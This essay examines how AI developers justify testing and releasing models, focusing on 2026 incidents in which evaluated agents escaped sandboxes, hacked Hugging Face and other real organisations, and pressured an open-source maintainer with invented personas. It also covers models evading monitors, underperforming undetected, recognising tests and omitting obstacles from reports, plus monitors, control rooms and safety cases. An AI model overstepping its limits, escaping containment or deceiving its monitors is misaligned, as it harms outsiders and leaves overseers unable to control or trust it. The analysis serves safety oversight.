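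Altman's defence was partly that people should start using AI agents early, to get a feel for the world as agents become more capable. That may benefit society as a whole, but it is no reason for someone who would rather not take part to accept the risk. Developers have since given a better justification. OpenAI argues that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so a developer needs limited, monitored deployment and the ability to stop. Anthropic similarly argues that tests can't perfectly match how people browse the web, and adds that the work is urgent because other companies' browser agents are already appearing. Competition is a weaker reason, because a rival's product does not make Anthropic's own any safer, although what Anthropic learns about attacks may help others defend against them.

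OpenAI's handling of its long-running model also answers part of Mizrahi's objection. He complained that Altman had not said how the company would deal with the problems it found, and in this case OpenAI dealt with them before restoring access. But its own staff were using that model, whereas Mizrahi was worried about products released to the public.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Mizrahi accepts tests on people if they are informed volunteers, and the developers accept that a first test should be small. They still disagree about whether people must consent to take part and who decides when the group is large enough. The browser pilot came fairly close to what Mizrahi asked for, since its users applied to join and Anthropic told them about the attacks that still worked, but the people who wrote to those users had no choice about being involved.

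His charge is much stronger against the GPT-4o update. OpenAI didn't announce it in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Within two days, OpenAI expanded the update from a small test to everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT, including people who relied on it for deeply personal advice. They couldn't consent to a change they didn't know about, and OpenAI could have learned the same things by testing it on a small fraction of them.

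## When the test itself harmed outsiders

The people exposed to the GPT-4o update were at least using ChatGPT. In 2026, AI models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of companies that had no connection with the models. For those companies, the evaluation was the first test, though the testers hadn't intended that.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers that limit what a model's code can reach. OpenAI had tested the sandboxes and assumed they kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left out many of the safeguards that its customers' versions have.

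Both kinds of isolation failed. The agents, mostly copies of an unreleased research model, exchanged messages, reached the internet and searched for answers to the evaluation. On 9 July they got into someone's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. Over the next few days they got into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and took credentials for its messaging system. Some private evaluation data ended up in a public dataset.

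Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The company disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found out only after a security alert on 19 July. By then, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day and disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

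OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity brought down an internal service on 4 July, the leaders who dealt with it didn't know what the messages meant. They had the service repaired and resumed the evaluations, and within days the agents were communicating and online again. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but didn't run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

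METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore covers the attack but not the warnings in May or the alert on 19 July.

The design of the evaluation made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but many kept attacking Hugging Face because they misunderstood how OpenAI would mark them. The attack did not improve their scores. Poor containment also made the results unreliable, because the agents could look up the answers.

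### Anthropic's misconfigured exercises

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told its models, and itself believed, that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open, so the models didn't have to break out of anything.

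Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had harmed three organisations. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

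The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations the same day. It found the three cases on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, although the earliest of these incidents dated from April. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports.

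Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If such runs were spread evenly, a sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including one. The breaches went unnoticed for months, which is unsurprising because Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the runs.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation. Anthropic now thinks the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and were willing to do harm to complete a task. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and added clearer signs that its surroundings were real, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have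 stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added one, but expects other gaps remain.

### Live internet access at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what a capable attacker could achieve. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems but offered little protection to anyone on the internet.

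AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

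On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They were using general monitoring because AISI had nothing designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. They stopped all the runs within about an hour, and AISI disabled internal access to the most capable models.

The lack of network restrictions surprised Willison, but he found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. The conditions can't be the whole explanation, because the models behaved differently in them. AISI reported that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong, compared with one of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. The nine runs were not independent, since some agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. But Kumari reports a similar difference from a later analysis in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted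 real GitHub project in test*. When Anthropic replayed the attack from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched it 83% of the time and three other models launched it between 0 and 13% of the time. Testers therefore can't assume that conditions that were safe for one model will be safe for the next.

Other testers have had similar problems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second outside tester disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI, and Kumari mentions a comparable case involving Meta's Muse Spark. METR's (2026) initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. That is encouraging, but Anthropic's first search missed a case.

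### Isolation needs evidence too

A developer runs a cyber evaluation because it doesn't know how good a model is at breaking into systems. But a software sandbox is safe only if the model isn't good enough to break out of it. A developer that justifies the test by pointing to the sandbox is assuming part of what the test is meant to measure. The sandbox's record with earlier models is limited evidence that it will hold, because those models were weaker attackers.

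Stronger evidence would come from a barrier that doesn't depend on the model's skill, such as a test network with no connection to anything else. Someone still has to check that the connection is absent, and that check would have prevented Anthropic's incidents. Where the barrier is software, the testers can first have the model itself try to get out, under close supervision and inside a second sandbox with no internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to do this before an evaluation. This tests the barrier against the model it has to contain, but as with any capability test, a failed escape shows only that the model didn't succeed this time. Anthropic recommends trying at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs and each one is another chance to escape.

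Evaluations can also be more dangerous than the products they are meant to clear for release, because testers remove important safeguards. In a test that OpenAI built after the July breach, using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding infrastructure. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did. An evaluation without these protections needs at least as careful a justification as a pilot with customers.

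That justification has to account for people outside the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the July breach to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't even passengers. The outsiders in these cases included a cloud company's customer, a security firm and the maintainer of an open-source project. None had agreed to take part or could have withdrawn, and some learned of the attack only because the tester told them.

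A risk assessment for an evaluation should therefore name the outsiders a failure could harm and estimate how badly. It should also state who would notice, how quickly the tester would warn the victims and who would pay for repairs. Harm during a trial can outweigh what the tester learns, as in the worked case, so the assessment has to include harm to outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number doesn't show how serious the incidents were, but it is too large for testers to treat harm to outsiders as a rare accident.

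### Conditions for restarting

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when it had put new safety and security requirements in place.

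Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own cyber evaluations. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Both the outside and internal evaluations had resumed under new conditions by the end of August.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Stronger sandboxes, with controls meant to ensure that one breach doesn't open a route to the internet | No internet access by default in cyber evaluations, and a check of the set-up before each one |
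| Monitoring | Automated review of reasoning and actions whenever models of GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above train or take tests with tools | A live monitor that ends a run and alerts a person if the model goes beyond its task |
| The model and its task | Stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training | Tasks that testers have confirmed are solvable, with explicit limits on what the model may do |
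| Still on hold at the end of August | Some smaller experimental training runs | Some high-risk training environments |

When OpenAI's monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had applied such a rule in May, staff might have stopped the work after the first unauthorised internet access. The company says monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

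One of Anthropic's conditions, which takes very little effort to meet, is that testers should tell a model that it must not use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. If somebody has set up the network wrongly, the instruction still applies, but a model that has been falsely told it has no access may treat real companies as part of the exercise.

OpenAI's new controls soon failed in one respect when a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI says it contained the incident, and it again paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on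 1 October with internet access barred.

The evidence that the repairs work comes mostly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses in the company's internal systems. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI had also tested its sandboxes before July, so an outside check of their isolation before each restart would be worth a delay.

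### Whether such tests should stop

One response to these incidents is to stop dangerous evaluations until testers can show that the evaluations are contained. The people at risk didn't choose to take part, and the delay may be short. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and uncovered flaws that its agents could otherwise have found during an ordinary run. Continuing with the set-ups used in July would have been very hard to defend.

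The objection to stopping such tests is that a model is just as dangerous when nobody measures what it can do. A company that stopped testing but kept training would know less about a growing risk. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. AISI considers the behaviour seen in these tests to be the kind its evaluations are meant to uncover.

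Sealed tests may also fail to show how a model treats real targets. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and found that two newer models caused harm less often, though still at worrying rates. The models caused harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because that was true, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real internet.

OpenAI's experience suggests that developers can still measure abilities under stricter containment. Six weeks after disclosing its role in the breach, while working under tighter controls, it announced that its new model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. The case for stopping tests is therefore strongest when they involve live internet access or unverified isolation,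 and weak when testers have shown that the network is sealed.

Testers may still need real systems to answer some questions about a model's behaviour. They could use systems that organisations have volunteered as targets, block the model's access to everything else and have staff watch each run. If even that is too risky, the developer should hold back both the test and the release. Otherwise it would be giving customers a model whose behaviour it had considered too dangerous to test.

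## How developers justify going ahead in their own documents

A developer that goes ahead with a model usually publishes its reasons in a system card, a risk report or a launch announcement. Its safety policy sets out when it must give them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the features these policies share, including commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. Developers' reasons for going ahead take four main forms, and most documents combine them.

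| Form | What the developer argues | A decision it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | The model lacks the dangerous ability | Treating GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" and not "Critical" in cybersecurity |
| Precaution | The model may have the ability, so the safeguards should assume it does | Releasing Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections |
| Comparison | The model is no more dangerous than something already in use | Releasing GPT-6 Astra after GPT-5.6 Sol |
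| Safety case | A chain of claims and evidence leads to the conclusion that the risk is acceptable | Continuing a large training run, under OpenAI's proposals of September 2026 |

### Showing that an ability is absent

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which became stricter as models became more dangerous. Before May 2025, Anthropic released its models at ASL-2 because its tests let it rule out that they had crossed the next threshold. A model would cross that threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

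Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability lets a developer avoid stronger safeguards, but the argument has all the weaknesses of tests on the model alone. It also gets harder to make as scores rise and testers disagree. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and rated it "High" for biological and chemical abilities, which implies that the model is not "Critical". The blogger thezvi reviewed OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and found mixed evidence. On OpenAI's own tests, the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at the "High" level and slightly better at the "Critical" level. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. SecureBio, another outside tester, found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats.

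Thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, but this is a guess, and tests with different questions can disagree for more ordinary reasons. Still, OpenAI reports that this model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so a score that hasn't risen is now weaker evidence that an ability is missing. The company has sensibly begun preparing for the "Critical" threshold in biology.

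### Acting as if the threshold were crossed

Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models crossed the weapons threshold, but in May 2025 it could not do so for Claude Opus 4. It applied its ASL-3 safeguards even though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. These safeguards included classifiers that block help with such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as "High" and applied the matching safeguards.

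A developer that treats a model as having reached one capability threshold, as a precaution, must still argue that the model lacks the capabilities that define the next. Anthropic still had to rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter ASL-4 safeguards, and OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT agent as "High" still implied that it was not "Critical".

The decision on GPT-6 Astra disrupted OpenAI's own work much more. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level even during development. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts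 major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of tasks were still on hold almost two weeks later, and that the new standards had caused significant costs and delays.

Meanwhile OpenAI gathered better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was "Critical".

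This was a good sequence, because the company acted on a suspicion while investigating it and had an answer in under four weeks. Nobody has settled the biological suspicions of 2025 in the same way, and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was too small to do so.

In the worked case, release was worth −60 because of a 10% chance of a hazard that would do 1,500 units of harm. Safeguards that prevented 80% of the harm would cut the expected harm from 150 to 30 and make release worth 90 − 30 = 60, less the cost of the safeguards. If that cost is ignored, preventing 40% of the harm would be enough to break even. The developer can therefore go ahead without knowing whether the model is dangerous, if it knows roughly how well the safeguards work.

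The safeguards must also improve as the developer becomes more certain of the hazard. If the hazard were certain, safeguards that prevented 80% of the harm would still leave a loss of 300, compared with a benefit of 100 from a safe release. They would have to prevent more than 93% of the harm for the benefit to outweigh the rest. These figures exaggerate the expected harm, because a model with a dangerous ability won't always cause harm, but a safeguard that was good enough for a "cannot rule out" finding in August might still have been too weak for a "Critical" one in September.

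OpenAI did strengthen Astra's safeguards in between. In its tests of attempts to bypass the models' cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About one request in twelve still got past Astra itself, and an attacker can try many times, so protection also depends heavily on the classifiers and account monitoring around the model. OpenAI also limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

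OpenAI concluded from this evidence that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It gave no figure for the remaining risk or for the most risk it would accept.

### Comparing a model with what is already there

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Five of the seven main points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compare the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, and four of those comparisons favour Astra. For example, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach. In runs that imitated the original conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

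Comparing a new model with an older one has an advantage over relying on absolute scores. If a test is too easy or its judge too lenient, the fault affects both models and partly cancels out. The developer also knows something about how the older model has behaved in use. But the faults don't cancel if one model recognises tests more often than the other, and thezvi describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of evaluations. Its perfect record could mean that it behaves better or that it is better at recognising tests.

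A model that fails less often can also do more harm. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but customers give it ten times as many tasks because it is more useful. It will misbehave five times as often in total, and each incident may be worse if the new model is better at carrying out attacks.

Developers also compare themselves with their rivals. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective.

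Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026. It had found its preset capability thresholds more ambiguous than expected, and considered the science of evaluation too undeveloped to settle whether a model had crossed one. It now publishes regular risk reports, which discuss threats, capabilities and safeguards together and assess the overall risk. It also dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on.

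The risk reports make it easier for Anthropic to be candid, because it can describe a doubt, such as the one about evaluation awareness, without having to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. But outsiders can enforce a threshold more easily than an overall assessment.

The argument against pausing while rivals continue is much stronger for misuse than for a model that acts outside its limits by itself. If a criminal can get the same help from another company's model, withholding one model prevents little harm. But the risk of an accident adds up across developers. If two developers each have a 1% chance of losing control of a model with disastrous results, the chance that at least one of them does is about 2%, and it falls to 1% if either stops.

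Small declines in safety can add up when a developer only requires each model to be no worse than the last. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI judged this tolerable partly because GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break rules. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests, while its scores on most alignment tests were about the same as GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI compared it mainly with GPT-6 Astra, and a reader who looks only at that comparison will miss the earlier decline from GPT-5.6 Sol.

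A developer can reduce this drift by comparing each new model with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. It can also set an absolute threshold, such as a minimum share of hidden sabotage that its monitors must catch, and refuse to release any model that doesn't meet it.

### Taking a safety case apart

A safety case sets out a developer's reasons for going ahead so that critics can follow and attack them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes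 that the guidelines cover only frontier reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

Suppose a developer's main claim is that continuing a training run will not lead the model to cause serious harm outside its test environment. The developer argues that the model would have to attempt something harmful, get out of its environment and avoid being stopped, all three together. Each of these gives a supporting claim, and OpenAI's guidelines indicate what evidence the developer could offer for it.

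| Supporting claim | Evidence | Unresolved doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to attempt harm | Checks of the training data by agents and people; penalties for exploiting the test environment; limits on awareness of testing that block the run | A model may behave well only when it recognises a test |
| It can't get out | Attacks on the sandbox by versions of the model from the same run, and on every service the model can reach | The attackers may have missed a route that the model will find |
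| Staff will stop it in time | Live monitoring that misses few harmful actions; automatic pauses; records that nobody can alter | GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to |

Laying the case out like this shows that the three protections may fail together, like Littlewood and Strigini's backup systems. A model skilled enough to break out of a sandbox may also be skilled enough to hide what it is doing.

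OpenAI's guidelines also recommend hiding the model's written reasoning from the automated graders that decide what behaviour to reward in training. If the graders saw it, the model could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving as before, and monitors would lose much of the evidence they rely on.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends this approach to research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, employees who start using a model can give it access to the company's code, its Slack messages and the wider internet, which is barred during training. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. Evidence of containment during training no longer supports the case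 for going ahead at that point, so the developer needs a new argument as well as new approval.

OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff then have another 30 minutes to check it. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour before anyone gives the instruction, unless an automatic safeguard stops it sooner. A safety case should estimate the harm possible in that hour rather than in 35 seconds.

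### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work. Jain described a trade-off with laziness. An agent that stops at every obstacle is of little use, but one that never stops will eventually bypass a restriction. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

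This is the clearest case in OpenAI's documents of evidence stopping a release. The tests had real value because their results changed the company's decision even though it had a finished product and strong competition. The decision was also broadly consistent with OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o update, to block launches over bad behaviour.

OpenAI seems to have held back GPT-6.1 Astra for reasons other than its capability thresholds. The company's framework tracks risks that are, among other things, measurable, severe and "net new". In April 2025 these were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards did not yet meet the criteria, so OpenAI left them as subjects for research. Some of the company's worst failures in 2026 were of those two kinds. Jain's reasons for holding back Astra also concerned how the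 model used its abilities, which a capability threshold does not measure.

A developer also gives up less by withholding an update than by withholding a breakthrough. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI had a successor ready 50 days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company used the time to build stronger safeguards.

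Poor reporting to users was one of OpenAI's two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI found that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, and the problem may be mild enough to accept. But Jain's statement gave no score that a model had to reach, so outsiders could not tell from it whether the new model had met OpenAI's standard for release or OpenAI had lowered that standard.

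### Outside assessors and what they may see

A safety case is more convincing if someone with no stake in the release has tried to refute it. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four may receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

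Apollo's assignment is the closest to testing a safety case. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi explains that Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A clean record of internal use would mean much less if monitors could not detect subversive reasoning. OpenAI's findings about GPT-6 Astra already cast some doubt on the claim about monitors.

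METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's tests may have missed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work.

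The publication rules are better than giving OpenAI a veto. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal weakens its report. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that. Transluce has less freedom because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, whose first tests the public is least likely to hear about.

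Critics object that this is far less access than Altman promised. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale as saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three former OpenAI safety researchers consider the terms unacceptable. One recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the negotiations were needed after Altman's promise.

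OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. A pilot is a reasonable way to begin, and METR's earlier work on the Hugging Face incident showed that outsiders can learn a lot from partial access. But assessors who must request each conversation need to know whom to ask for, and employees often know about problems that no outsider would think to ask about. A follow-on assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would have an outsider examine how evaluation results affect release decisions, a step where a justification can go wrong.

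### A limit that applies to everyone

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on common limits. They would promise not to develop models beyond a given level until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's reasoning. This would address the drift from comparing each model with the last, because the limit would stay the same however many small steps developers took towards it.

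Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability pᵢ at each of N places in a text, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pN) / N

A lower value means better predictions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appear when the value fell below 0.8, which corresponds to a probability above about 45%. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.7 and 0.68, a probability of about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be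 and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

That admission is a strong reason for a limit that doesn't depend on naming the danger in advance, but perplexity is an imperfect measure to base it on. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 130. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their penalties per token are 1.00 and 0.72. The second looks far more advanced although it is no better at predicting the text. Developers could reduce this problem by testing models on the same text and dividing the total penalty by the number of characters instead of tokens.

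Perplexity also does not capture improvements made after the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that by OpenAI's figures GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated the two as nearly the same, although GPT-5.2 could reason through problems that GPT-4 could not. Pachocki recognises these weaknesses and wants to use other measurements as well.

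IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, added a little to it on 1 December. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set limit, and that the test for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They did not specify how to enforce this. The proposal does not yet commit any company to act, but it acknowledges that a company's own standards are hard to hold while its rivals keep going.

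### Who makes the final decision

Near a threshold, every form of justification depends on somebody's judgement. People at the developer decide whether mixed test results rule out an ability, whether safeguards minimise the risk "sufficiently" and whether a model is close enough to its predecessor. Anthropic argues that evaluation science can't yet do better, and the confusing biological results for GPT-6.2 Astra support that claim. GPT-6.1 Astra was also stopped on the basis of judgement, when a mechanical reading of the capability thresholds might have allowed it. But a developer can make its judgement easier to check by publishing the probability it assigned to serious harm, the result that would have changed its mind and any disagreement among the people it consulted.

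The people who judge the model work for the company that wants to release it. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI also writes the rules it applies. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its framework in August, the same month it was deciding how to rate Astra under the existing one. There may be good reasons to update rules that were more than a year old, but a regulator would normally finish a case under the old rules before anyone with an interest in the result could change them.

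Commercial pressure is strongest on the executives who make the final decision. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Neither fact shows that the release was premature. Both companies can also point to decisions that went against their commercial interests. OpenAI withheld a model and paused its most important training, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. OpenAI also says it wants common standards because it has to make these decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable ones.

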